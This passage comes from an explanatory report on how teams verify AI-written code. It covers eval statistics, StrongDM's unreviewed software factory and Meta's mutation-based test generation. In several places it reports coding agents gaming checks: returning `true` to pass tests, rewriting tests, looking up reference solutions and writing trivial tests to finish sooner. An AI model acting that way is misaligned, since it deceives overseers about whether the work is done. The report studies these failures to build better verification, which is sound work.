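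Anthropic also had its AI code reviewer re-examine the pull requests behind the idle-session bug. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging for future reviews, but Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after shipping the bug. A test on one known bug also doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on sound changes.

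### Building an agent-level eval

Vercel's *Agents are users, so your software needs evals* recommends running the same tasks before and after a change and grading the results. To find out whether a new system prompt makes a coding agent worse, for example, a team could take these steps:

1. Collect tasks, each with some starting code, a request and a known solution. The known solution shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts correct work.
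2. Choose a grader for each task. Tests can judge whether the code works, and an LLM judge can assess qualities such as readability. Anthropic advises grading the result and not the exact steps, because agents often find valid methods that nobody expected.
3. Run the current version of the agent several times on each task. Each attempt is a trial and starts from a clean copy of the code. The results are the baseline.
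4. Run the new version in the same way, with only the prompt changed.
5. Compare the pass rates, and read the records of some of the failures.

Reading the records can reveal a faulty grader. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found several faults, including that the grader required 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. After the team fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

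When the team changes the model, the instructions, the tools or a default setting, it is safer to rerun the baseline than to reuse an old score, because the machines running the eval also affect the results. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same model and harness scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without limits on computing resources than with strict ones. Anthropic's engineers also noticed, but did not formally measure, that pass rates varied with the time of day. Differences like these could easily hide a 3-point decline or create the appearance of one.

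### One success in five, or five out of five

Suppose an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent. Over k attempts, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.9 and k = 5, the same agent looks almost perfect on pass@k (0.99999) and unreliable on pass^k (0.59).

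pass@k is reasonable when something can reliably pick out the successful attempt, such as a program that checks a mathematical proof. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, is sceptical of the measure because extra attempts make an agent look exponentially better. For a safety control, pass^k is the better choice. Customers usually rely on a single attempt, and four good runs do not undo the harm from a bad one.

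Teams can adopt pass@k without meaning to. *Building an internal agent* describes a company that runs evals on every pull request to its agent's code. Most runs give mixed results, so the author is considering a gate that would accept an eval if it passed "at least once in three tries", which is pass@3. If an update reduced the agent's success rate on a task from 95% to 60%, the agent would still pass this gate 94% of the time.

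A high pass^k over a few trials is weak evidence about rare harms. An agent that leaks personal data once in 1,000 runs completes five trials without a leak 99.5% of the time. A team needs about 3,000 trials without a leak to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

The formulas also apply to individual tasks, not to an average over a suite. If an agent always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the other 10%, both measures average 0.9 however many attempts it gets.

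### Why a 3-point drop looks like noise

Suppose the old version of an agent passes 80% of 500 tasks, and the new version passes 77% of a different 500. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for judging such a gap. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap typically varies by chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 points. By the usual standard, a gap counts as statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 5 points here. If the update had no effect, a gap of at least 3 points in one direction or the other would still appear about a quarter of the time. If the update really lowered the pass rate by 3 points, the comparison would detect this only about 22% of the time.

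Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks. To detect a true 3-point drop 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the team needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.16) / 0.03² ≈ 2,800

tasks per version. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate, the 0.84 from the detection rate, and each 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2. Because the formula divides by the square of the drop, detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many tasks.

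Anthropic's first set of evals may have been too small to show the effect of the length limits, or it may have lacked the kinds of tasks the limits affected. The post-mortem gives no task counts, so outsiders cannot tell which.

Running more evals also produces more false alarms. If a team runs 20 unrelated evals of this size on a harmless update, there is a 92% chance that at least one will drop by 3 points or more. If the team counts a drop only when the same eval falls that far for two models, the chance is still about 24%. The 3% drop that Anthropic found could have been partly luck, depending on how many evals it ran and how large they were. But removing a line from a prompt is a small change, so it made sense to act without waiting for proof.

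Anthropic distinguishes capability evals, made up of tasks the agent still struggles with, from regression evals, which it should pass nearly every time. Scores near 100% vary less by chance, so a team can detect a drop from 99% to 96% with about 420 tasks per version. But regression tasks are easy for the agent, and an update may harm only its work on hard ones.

### Comparing versions on the same tasks

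A team can compare two versions with fewer tasks if both attempt the same ones. Neither version can then score higher by getting easier tasks, and only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison.

Suppose the old version passes 400 of 500 tasks and the new one passes 385 of the same 500. Their results differ on 45 tasks, of which 30 are passed only by the old version and 15 only by the new one. The standard error is now about √45 / 500, or 1.3 points, so the 3-point drop is more than two standard errors and counts as significant. With this much agreement, about 780 tasks are enough to detect such a drop reliably, compared with 2,800 without pairing.

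The saving depends on how closely the two versions agree. Kotawala (2026) examined 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* and found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. At that rate, 2,800 tasks would fall to about 1,300. Kotawala also warns that one shortcut for adapting ordinary sample-size calculators to paired data gives only about half the sample size needed.

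Two versions of one agent probably agree more often than two different models do. But an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so the versions can disagree for reasons unrelated to the update. Running more trials per task reduces this noise. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that increasing the trials per question from one to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

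Running more trials can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks. Miller found that on a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large as it would be if the questions were treated as independent. A coding suite with many tasks from the same project could have the same problem.

Even with pairing, small suites detect only large effects. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) considers a suite of 60 tasks in which every changed result goes in the same direction. At least six results must change for the difference to be significant, because five would all go the same way by chance about 6% of the time. The suite would detect a true 5-point change only about 8% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take 157 tasks. The 20 to 50 tasks that Anthropic recommends for a new suite can thus reveal a serious failure but not a slight decline.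 That recommendation is for early development, when most changes have large effects, and Anthropic notes that mature agents may need more.

### What the suites leave out

Adding tasks to an eval suite helps catch a fault only if one of them includes the situation that triggers it. The idle-session bug appeared only after a break of more than an hour, and a typical eval runs from start to finish without a break. Starting every trial from a clean copy is good practice because an agent can otherwise exploit earlier trials, as Anthropic once found when Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading their history. But clean starts also exclude faults that appear only when someone returns to an old session.

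Anthropic calls stale sessions a corner case, but a user may have one after leaving a session idle for an hour. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, singled out this bug among the three faults. A team could test for it by moving the program's clock forward an hour, resuming the session and sending two more requests. An ordinary program, without a model, could then check that the second request still includes the reasoning from the first. The test takes little effort, but someone has to think of checking the second request as well as the first.

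Unusual settings are difficult to cover in tests because each added setting multiplies the number of combinations. Five settings with three options each produce 243 combinations, and a team may need to check each one on several models. Lines in a prompt can also interact. The length limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing the new line with the old prompt might not have revealed the problem.

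A pass rate also doesn't measure how long the agent takes, how often the user has to correct it or how quickly it uses up the user's allowance. A team can record time and cost during its evals and compare them with the baseline. This comparison might have revealed the extra processing caused by the idle-session bug, if any task had included a long break.

After the decline, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also promised to give its code reviewer access to more repositories, to have more employees use the public build, and to put changes that might make the agent less capable through a trial period and a gradual release.

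The new evals would probably catch another prompt change like the length limits. Using the public build and releasing gradually are more useful against faults that no eval covers. A gradual release also provides a larger sample, because users can quickly produce thousands of sessions with each version. However, those sessions have no hidden tests to grade them, so Anthropic would have to rely on indirect signs, such as complaints or how often users undo the agent's work.

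### Turning an incident into a test

A team can also build a realistic new eval from each incident. Mullen and Gunderman suggest starting with one recent mistake, such as an agent declaring a task finished without running the tests, and checking for the action it left out. Anthropic's course for software teams recommends tracking how long it takes to turn a production incident into a permanent eval. Until that eval exists, another update could bring the fault back unnoticed.

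Such an eval is good at catching the same fault again, but it may miss a slightly different one. For example, a test that checks whether the agent's reasoning is kept after an idle hour would not detect an update that deleted the results of earlier commands, or one that deleted reasoning whenever a conversation became too long.

A team can make the eval more general by testing whether the agent remembers its earlier work, whatever might cause it to forget. For example, the team could have the agent investigate a bug and choose between two fixes, then interrupt the session with a long pause, a restart or several hours of other work. It would then ask for a further change that the agent can get right only if it remembers why it rejected the other fix. This eval could catch the idle-session bug and other causes of forgetting, including some the team hasn't thought of. It would probably not catch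 a harmful limit on message length, because that fault does not affect the agent's memory.

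## StrongDM: releasing code no person has read, on the strength of hidden scenarios

At Spotify and Anthropic, people still read some of the code that agents write. In July 2025, StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can reach a company's servers and databases, set up a three-person team to try working without human code review. McCarthy, StrongDM's technology chief and co-founder, started the team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan, and they call their system a software factory. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, February 2026) gives the team's two rules: people must not write code, and they must not review it.

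It is unclear how much of the software that StrongDM's customers use was made this way. StrongDM's *Factory* describes agents that generate production code without human review, and lists StrongDM ID, a system for managing identities and logins, among the team's products. But a comment in *Building Attractor*, a copy of a February 2026 Hacker News discussion, says StrongDM was not yet building its core product this way.

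### Why the team gave up on ordinary tests

The agents made little progress without tests, but once they had tests, they soon took shortcuts, such as writing a function that contained only `return true`. Suppose a function decides whether a user may open a database, and its only test checks that an administrator can. A function that always returns true would pass that test and give every user access.

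Agents could also rewrite any test stored with the code. The team therefore switched to scenarios, which each describe a user doing something from start to finish. The scenarios serve as held-out tests, but McCarthy writes only that the team "often" stores them outside the codebase, so the agents may be able to read some.

A scenario might have an administrator add a new salesperson to Okta, a service that manages employees' logins. The salesperson should then be able to open the sales team's Slack channel but not the payroll files. Simulated users act this out on the running software, and an LLM judge decides whether the result would probably satisfy a real user. The team uses a judge partly because much of its software contains AI agents, whose output varies too much for a test with one fixed answer.

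According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the coding agents keep revising until the held-out scenarios pass and stay passing, so the scenarios also determine when the agents stop.

### Working copies of Okta and Slack

*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code* (Willison, 2026) describes a visit to the team in October 2025. The team was building software to manage users' permissions across several connected services. Willison found this notable because security software is what one would least expect people to build from unreviewed AI code.

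Testing such software on the real services would run into rate limits, trigger abuse detection and cost money. The team's agents therefore built working copies of Okta, Slack, Jira, and Google Docs, Drive and Sheets. The copies accept the same requests as the originals and imitate their responses. The team can use them to run thousands of scenarios an hour and to test failures that would be too dangerous to cause on a live service.

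As Willison understood it, the agents built each copy from the service's public documentation. Taylor said the team also required the copies to work with the most popular client libraries, the ready-made code developers use to communicate with each service. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes a further step, in which the team compares each copy with the live service until it finds no more differences.

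The libraries are a good check because other people wrote them. If an agent misread a request's format, the library's requests will probably fail on the copy. But a library exercises only part of a service's behaviour, and a comparison covers only the situations someone tries.

The missing request limits could hide a fault. Suppose a customer lays off 500 people in one morning, and StrongDM's software sends Slack requests to close their accounts. The real Slack might reject some requests for arriving too quickly. If the software doesn't retry them, those accounts stay open. All 500 accounts would close in every run on a copy without limits. The team could add the limit to the copy, but someone would first have to realise that it mattered.

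Services also change, so an accurate copy can become inaccurate. A commenter in *Building Attractor*, who claimed to be a former StrongDM customer, expected constant breakage for this reason. A team could detect such changes early by regularly rerunning a sample of its scenarios on the real services.

### What a score of 98% can hide

McCarthy calls the team's measure of success "satisfaction" and defines it as the share of observed runs, across all scenarios, that probably satisfy the user:

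satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all observed runs

Suppose the team runs 100 scenarios 20 times each, and the judge is satisfied with 1,960 of the 2,000 runs, for a score of 98%. The 40 failures might be spread across 40 scenarios that each fail once, or they might all come from two scenarios that fail every time. If one of those two is the removal of a departed employee's access, software that scores 98% would never lock out anyone who leaves.

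The team can avoid this by checking each scenario's results separately and requiring every run of the most serious ones to pass. It may already do so, since its agents are supposed to keep working until the scenarios pass, but StrongDM has not published its threshold.

A satisfaction score can also miss security flaws because a user with too much access has no reason to complain. If the new salesperson can open the payroll files, everything the salesperson wanted to do still works, so the judge will probably accept the run unless the scenario includes an attempt to open those files. A commenter in *Building Attractor* similarly argues that testers who work from outside the code won't try to slip a command into a database query unless someone who understands the code tells them to look for that weakness.

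### The rule of three

Suppose the team fixes both faults and then sees no failures at all. If a program completes n independent runs without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With a true failure rate of p, the chance of n successful runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

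p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for small p because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p.

If 20 removals of a departed employee's access all succeed, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 15%. After 3,000 successful removals, the limit is 0.1%. With the copied services, the team could complete 3,000 runs in about an hour.

The rule holds only for situations like those in the sample. If all 3,000 runs involve an employee with one account, they provide no evidence about an employee with two, or about one who leaves while Slack is unavailable. If the team had drawn its 100 scenarios at random from everything its customers do, and all of them always passed, up to about 3% of customers' situations could still fail. The rule's n would be 100 however often the team ran each scenario. In practice, people and models choose the scenarios, so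 even the 3% limit isn't justified.

The judge also has to recognise failures. If it notices only half of them, 3,000 runs without a reported failure put the limit at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If it never recognises a certain kind of failure, no number of runs sets a limit on how often that kind happens.

Stopping at the first perfect result weakens the evidence too. Suppose every version of a program fails in 3% of runs. Any one version then has about a 5% chance of passing 100 runs in a row. If the agents produce up to 30 versions and stop at the first perfect result, they have a 77% chance of getting one, even though that version is no better than the others. StrongDM's requirement that scenarios stay passing is a partial defence, because another 100 runs would expose a lucky version about 95% of the time. A stronger defence is to hold back another set of scenarios until the agents have finished.

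### Scenarios that nobody wrote

Willison compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality team, which is expensive but highly effective. Hiding the scenarios prevents agents from memorising the answers or editing the tests, and SpecBench showed how much higher a program can score on visible tests than on held-out ones. But StrongDM's agents get feedback from the scenarios while they work, and the Microsoft experiment showed that agents can tailor their code to tests they cannot read.

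Hiding the scenarios also doesn't make up for missing ones, such as a scenario that checks whether a departed employee's access is removed. An outside quality team might think of this case because its members have different experience from the programmers. StrongDM's scenarios may be less independent than an outside team's. In *Building Attractor*, a member of StrongDM's team describes using language models to develop the specification, then the validation, then the program. A misunderstanding in the specification can carry over into the other two.

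Another commenter gives an example in which a feature must be blocked in a certain country. The coding agent writes software that determines users' locations from a label called X-Country in their requests. The testing agent sends requests with different labels and confirms that the software refuses the right ones. Every run passes, but users can get around the block by changing the label. The commenter had not tried this with a real agent, and a current model might well notice the flaw. The copied services carry a similar risk. If a model misreads Okta's documentation, the same misreading can end up in both the product and the copy, so the two will work together despite the error.

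The team has ways to find situations that neither it nor its models imagined. *The Principles* lists incident replays, customer interviews and adversarial use among the possible sources of feedback. Incidents are especially useful for finding such situations. But StrongDM does not report how many scenarios came from these sources.

Outsiders can inspect some of the team's code because the team released CXDB, a program of about 32,000 lines that stores agents' conversation histories. After a few minutes of reading, a commenter in *Building Attractor* listed several likely bugs and poor practices, but was not certain that any were bugs. The program silently replaced some errors with default values and chose how to handle others by searching for words in its own error messages. A team member welcomed the feedback, explained that the team had decided to release the code only days earlier, and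 promised to have agents work on it.

A scenario would reveal an ignored error only if the error occurred during the run and visibly affected the result. A person reading the code can see that the program ignores the error even if it has never happened.

### Who answers for unread code

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the law assumes a person looked at the work. According to the essay, it is unclear whether the engineers, the model's provider or the seller is liable if an access system fails because of an error no person ever saw. The essay also argues that customers could not judge even an honest description of how the software was made, because no standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score and no audit method covers software tested on copies of services. Sellers still use the same disclaimers as when engineers read every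 line.

The essay suggests that a confident seller could offer a warranty based on its satisfaction scores or the accuracy of its copies, but notes that nobody has. Such a warranty would need to cover individual scenarios, since a seller could meet a promise of 98% overall satisfaction even if its software failed every time it was supposed to remove someone's access.

The essay probably overstates how hard it is to find a responsible party. StrongDM chose the process and sold the software, whether or not anyone read the code. The practical concern is more convincing. If the software fails, nobody may know why, because the engineers stopped reading code years earlier. The team's debugging system, which combines the software's logs with records of the agents' work, partly addresses this. If the agents still can't find the fault, a person will have to work through code that no colleague has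 read.

In navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), Chauhan argues that people are still accountable for what they release, but "one layer up", through the system they design. On this view, if the software fails to lock out a former employee, the engineers are accountable for not including a scenario that tests for this. This divides responsibility clearly, provided the company records who decided that the scenarios were sufficient.

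The security company Abnormal also runs a software factory, but a person must approve every production change. Abnormal's *How we turn raw Customer Bug Reports into merged PRs* describes how agents planned, wrote and tested a fix to a customer's dashboard. The on-call engineer marked the fix ready at 12:38 and approved it at 12:40, and a second engineer approved it about an hour later. The fix changed only two files, so a quick approval may have been reasonable. An approval shows who accepted a change, but it is weak evidence that the person examined the code closely.

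### What the team has published since

The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Two weeks later, the hardware security key maker Yubico (2026) announced a joint product with Delinea for software factories, among other uses. The product provides cryptographic proof that a verified person authorised an agent's action. This helps establish who is responsible, but a person can authorise a release without knowing that the code is wrong.

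Chauhan's May 2026 essay is more cautious than the February rules. Chauhan prefers a system in which agents complete routine work by themselves but riskier work waits for a person. Chauhan is advising other companies, so StrongDM's team may not have changed its own practice.

Chauhan also wants every pull request to include a run that shows the bug before the change, a run that shows it fixed afterwards, and a note of anything still uncertain. Agents must be allowed to conclude that no change is needed. Otherwise, an agent asked to fix a bug that doesn't exist may invent one and fix it.

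The essay lists ways a software factory can fail. The check may test the wrong thing, the agent may learn to satisfy the check instead of the user, a copied service may drift from the real one, or pull requests may pile up that nobody really reads. Chauhan does not report how often any of these has happened.

No failure data for StrongDM's factory have turned up, although commenters asked for defect rates as soon as the team published its method. The team's published accounts also contain no satisfaction scores. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the factory's unread code is more or less reliable than code that people review.

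They can't tell whether the method is worth its cost either. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on AI models for each engineer. Willison, who was impressed by the demonstrations, puts this at about $20,000 a month and finds the method much less interesting at that price.

The most useful figure StrongDM could publish is the number of faults customers found after release, split by whether an existing scenario should have caught them. Faults that a scenario should have caught would point to a poor judge or an inaccurate copy, while the rest would show how much the team had failed to anticipate.

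## Meta and others: generating tests for failures nobody listed

StrongDM's scenarios cover only the situations that a person or a model has described. Other methods produce checks without anyone listing each failure. A program can plant faults in the code, generate thousands of inputs, or compare new software with old.

### Testing the tests

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. It is easy to measure, and a line that never runs is untested. But a test can run a line without checking what that line does.

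Take a shop whose support staff may refund up to $100 themselves, while a manager has to approve anything larger:

```
if amount <= 100:
    approve()
else:
    ask_manager()
```

One test requests a refund of $50 and expects the program to approve it. Another requests $500 and expects the program to ask a manager. Together they run every line, so coverage is 100%. If someone changes the limit for automatic approval from $100 to $400, both tests still pass, although staff can now pay out four times as much without a manager's approval.

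Mutation testing makes such changes on purpose. A tool inserts a small fault, which turns the program into a "mutant", and reruns the tests. If any test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant survives and reveals a gap. The result is a score:

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that behave differently from the original

Tests with refunds of $100 and $101 would kill both the mutant with the higher limit and one that replaces "<=" with "<". But if refunds are always in whole dollars, no test can kill a mutant that uses "amount < 101", because it behaves exactly like the original. No program can identify all such equivalent mutants. Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) gives this as one reason companies rarely used mutation testing in its first five decades. Traditional tools also produced huge numbers of mutants, many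 of them unlike any bug a programmer would write.

Mutation testing works at any scale, and the ablation that exposed unused code in the Microsoft experiment was a coarse version of it. But even tests with a perfect mutation score miss some faults. If a customer who paid $100 asks for two refunds of $90, the shop's program approves both, because it has no rule about earlier refunds. Mutation testing only alters existing code, so it can't reveal a missing rule.

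### Planting privacy bugs at Meta

Meta used language models to produce fewer and more realistic mutants. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a tool called ACH that starts from a written concern, such as an account of an earlier privacy bug. It then works through the company's code one class (a small unit of a program) at a time:

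1. A model rewrites the class with a bug similar to the earlier one.
2. ACH runs the existing tests and keeps the mutant only if they all pass, since a fault they already catch needs no new test.
3. A model judges whether the mutant really behaves differently from the original.
4. A model writes a new test, and ACH keeps it only if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

In late 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes from seven platforms, including WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. The existing tests missed 9,095 of the mutants ACH generated, and ACH classified 4,660 of those as real changes in behaviour. It produced 571 tests. Engineers reviewed 191 of them and accepted 73%, but of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they considered only 36% possibly or definitely relevant.

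Of the 571 tests, 277 ran only lines that existing tests already ran. A team that judged new tests by coverage would have discarded these, even though each detects a fault that no existing test does. ACH killed 15% of the mutants, compared with 2.4% for an older Meta tool that aims only for coverage, but it still left most of the faults it had planted without a test.

The model that planted the faults sometimes left the code unchanged and only added a comment saying there was a bug. Such comments could mislead the model that judged equivalence, which on its own recognised 47% of the equivalent mutants. When Foster and colleagues first removed the added comments and discarded identical copies, it recognised 96%.

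### A test for each incoming change

All of ACH's tests pass on the current code, so none of them reveals an existing bug. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) calls these hardening tests, because they protect against future changes, and distinguishes them from catching tests, which should fail on the change under review. The paper estimates that a reviewer typically takes about eight hours to respond to a change, which leaves time to generate catching tests.

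In September 2025, Meta began generating tests for failures nobody had listed (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*). In the more successful of two methods, a model infers the purpose of a change from its code, title and summary, then lists ways an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong. The system plants each fault in the old code and writes tests that detect it. It then runs the tests on the actual change. A test that passes on the old code but fails on the new code is a candidate catch.

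The planted faults are guesses and may not include the real bug. The method relies on a long-standing finding about mutation testing that tests written to detect one fault often detect related ones, so it has some chance of catching a bug that neither the engineer nor the model identified.

Meta's other method makes no guesses about purpose. It treats the change itself as a planted fault and looks for any test that tells it apart from the old code. Becker and colleagues compared both with tests generated without knowledge of the change:

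| How the tests were made | Tests | Candidate catches | Share of changes with a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product of hardening | 13,001 | 29 (0.2%) | Not reported |
| Any passing test for the old code | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 3.6% |
| The same, but must add coverage | 1,440 | 14 (0.9%) | Not reported |
| ACH, applied to the old code | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Change treated as a fault | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 4.0% |
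| Inferred purpose and risks | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 7.9% |

Meta says its two change-aware methods produce about four times as many catches as hardening tests, counting candidates rather than confirmed bugs. Most candidates are false alarms because engineers usually change code to change what it does. Many other false alarms come from bad tests, such as one that requires a function to be called a certain number of times.

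A set of rules and several LLM judges therefore score each candidate. For instance, a test looks promising if it reveals different behaviour after a change that was only supposed to tidy the code. Discarding the lowest-scoring candidates reduced the work of human reviewers by about 70%. Becker and colleagues believe this missed no real bugs, but they did not measure it.

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, they sent messages about the most promising candidates to 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production. The other 33 messages count as false alarms, so 19.5% of the messages were right.

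That would be a poor rate for a gate that blocks changes, but here engineers only had to answer a question. An engineer might be told that an expression used to be true and is now false, and asked whether this was intended. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. At five minutes each, all 33 would have taken less than three hours, which is little time to spend on preventing four serious failures.

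The results don't show how many bugs the tests missed. Meta ran the system only on changes that another model had rated high-risk, and did not report how many of those later caused trouble. The tests also have to pass on the old code, so they can't check a feature that the old code lacked.

Meta (2026) presents the method as a response to the pace of agent-written code, partly because the tests are never added to the codebase, so nobody has to maintain them. But the method still depends on an engineer who knows what the change should do. An engineer who only skimmed an agent's code will find it harder to answer "Is this expected?"

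A similar system has found bugs in open-source projects. In *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a model writes down which behaviour a pull request should change and which it should preserve, then generates tests for both. One pull request to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, was meant to skip dead links to Vimeo videos in Patreon posts. The new check passed the link on in a format that the next function could not read, so the check rejected working links too. The model had written that posts with working videos should download as before, and its test for this passed on the old code and failed on the new code.

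Fu and colleagues ran the system on 1,459 recently merged pull requests. It reported nine bugs, and the projects' maintainers have confirmed eight, all of which had got past the projects' own tests and reviewers. The system took about 15 minutes per pull request, or roughly 46 hours of running time for each confirmed bug. It still makes many mistakes. On a benchmark of 154 pull requests, half of which had broken something, its best F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.61, compared with 0.52 for Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 5.

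### Rules that should hold for every input

A conventional test supplies one input and the expected result. A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every input, and a library such as Hypothesis generates thousands of inputs to try to find one that breaks it. For the shop, the rule could be that no customer gets back more than they paid. If the library generates orders with several refunds, it will soon try something like two $90 refunds on a $100 order. This reveals the missing rule, which mutation testing could not do, without anyone having to think of that case.

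Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends such tests for agents' code because they reach unusual cases that people and agents tend to miss. Osmani lists four kinds of rule that suit almost any project:

- Encoding a value and then decoding it gives back the original.
- Certain limits always hold, such as an account balance never falling below zero.
- Repeating an action, such as a retry, has the same effect as doing it once.
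- An optimised program gives the same results as a simple, slow one.

Osmani also points out that the generated inputs don't share the bias of the agent that wrote the code, but the same agent may have written the rule. If the agent misread the refund policy, the rule will probably contain the same mistake.

A rule can also be too weak. A program that refuses every refund satisfies a rule against paying out too much, just as the empty list that GenProg returned counted as sorted. The shop needs another rule, for example that a customer who returns an item within 30 days gets the money back.

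The inputs matter as well. Suppose a fault affects only refunds of exactly $100.00, and the library picks amounts evenly from the 100,000 possible ones up to $1,000. The chance that 1,000 attempts include the faulty amount is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 1%

Engineers can direct the library towards amounts near the limit, but only if they know where the limits in the program are.

### The old system as the answer key

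A differential test runs two systems on the same inputs and reports any difference in their results. Osmani recommends it for large migrations, where the new system should behave like the old one, and suggests using random inputs or a sample of real traffic.

For example, an insurer might rewrite the program that calculates its premiums. The team runs both versions on 50,000 of last month's quote requests. Twelve results differ by a cent because the new version rounds at a different step. The team found this without having written a test for rounding or having to work out the right premium for any of the requests.

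Osmani advises teams to ignore irrelevant differences in the comparison, such as extra spaces, and to keep a list of the differences they have approved. The coding agent could hide a bug by adding the resulting difference to that list, so the list needs to be protected from the agent.

The method assumes that the old system was right. If the insurer has been overcharging drivers under 25, the new program must overcharge them too to pass the test. The method also assumes that the sample includes the cases that matter, but a month of requests may not include any policies that start on 29 February.

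Finally, the two systems can give the same answers and still differ in ways the test doesn't record. When Honk changed a Spotify service so that every call opened a new pool of connections, the service's answers would have stayed the same. A differential test would have detected the problem only if it also counted connections or ran both versions under heavy load.

### How well agents test their own work

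Agents can write tests of all these kinds in minutes, but they often don't write tests for their own changes. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents, most of them by Codex. Of those that changed the program itself, only 49.6% also added or changed tests.

The rest depend on the project's existing tests, which often don't run the changed code at all. In merged pull requests, existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. CI can then pass almost regardless of what those lines do.

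When agents changed tests, coverage of the new code rose in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. In some of the Java pull requests, coverage could not rise because existing tests already ran every line. About three-quarters of the Python pull requests without a gain contained new tests, but those tests ran other code.

Error-handling code was the least tested. Even with the agents' own tests, 86% of the new error-handling lines in Java and 81% of those in Python never ran, though the Java figure covers only 43 lines. This code handles events such as a failed payment or a database that stops responding. It runs so rarely in normal use that a fault can go unnoticed for a long time.

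Coverage measures only whether a test runs the code. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether agents' tests would fail if the code stopped working. In each of 90 tasks, the agent had to write tests for one feature of a real project. The grader ran them on the working code, then replaced the relevant code with a stub that does nothing and ran them again. Every test had to pass the first time and fail the second. An LLM judge also checked whether the tests covered all the cases experts had listed.

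The best model, GPT-5.4, succeeded on 44% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39% in Claude Code and 43% in a simpler harness. According to *SWE Atlas*, Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the benchmark, some newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, began looking up the projects' own solutions. Scale changed the tasks in July 2026 to prevent this.

In one failure, GPT-5.4 wrote a test that looked reasonable but detected nothing. The task was to test a function that processes incoming email in paperless-ngx, a program that files documents. GPT-5.4 ran the function on messages that the program had already seen. It checked that the function returned 0, that a call counter was also 0, and that the mailbox still held two messages. A function that does nothing would meet the same conditions, so the test passed on the stub. The experts' solution used unread messages and checked that the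 function marked them as read.

Replacing a whole function is a crude mutation. A test that fails when the refund function is replaced may still pass when the refund limit rises from $100 to $400, so these scores probably overstate how well the tests would detect ordinary bugs.

Agents seem to write weaker tests when the tests are for their own code. In *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), agents running on six models wrote tests for 489 issues that human programmers had already fixed. Depending on the model, they fully succeeded on 33% to 67% of the issues. In another experiment, each agent had to set up the project, write the fix and test it in one session. Test quality, scored by reading the tests, was lower for all six models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most successful test writer, the score dropped from 91 to 69 out of 100.

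Guan and colleagues explain that the agents often wrote trivial tests that their own code was sure to pass, apparently to finish sooner. Such tests can meet the common requirement that a new test fail on the old code and pass on the new. For example, a test that only checks whether a new function exists meets this requirement even if the function returns the wrong answer. But the agents' code got worse when Guan and colleagues removed the test-writing step, so a team has good reason to ask agents for tests even if it doesn't accept them as proof that the code works.

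### Evidence from a running system

Osmani's first choice is an end-to-end test, which operates the running software as a user would. It is hard for faulty code to pass such a test, because the test checks a clear outcome, such as whether a customer can get from the shopping basket to the confirmation page.

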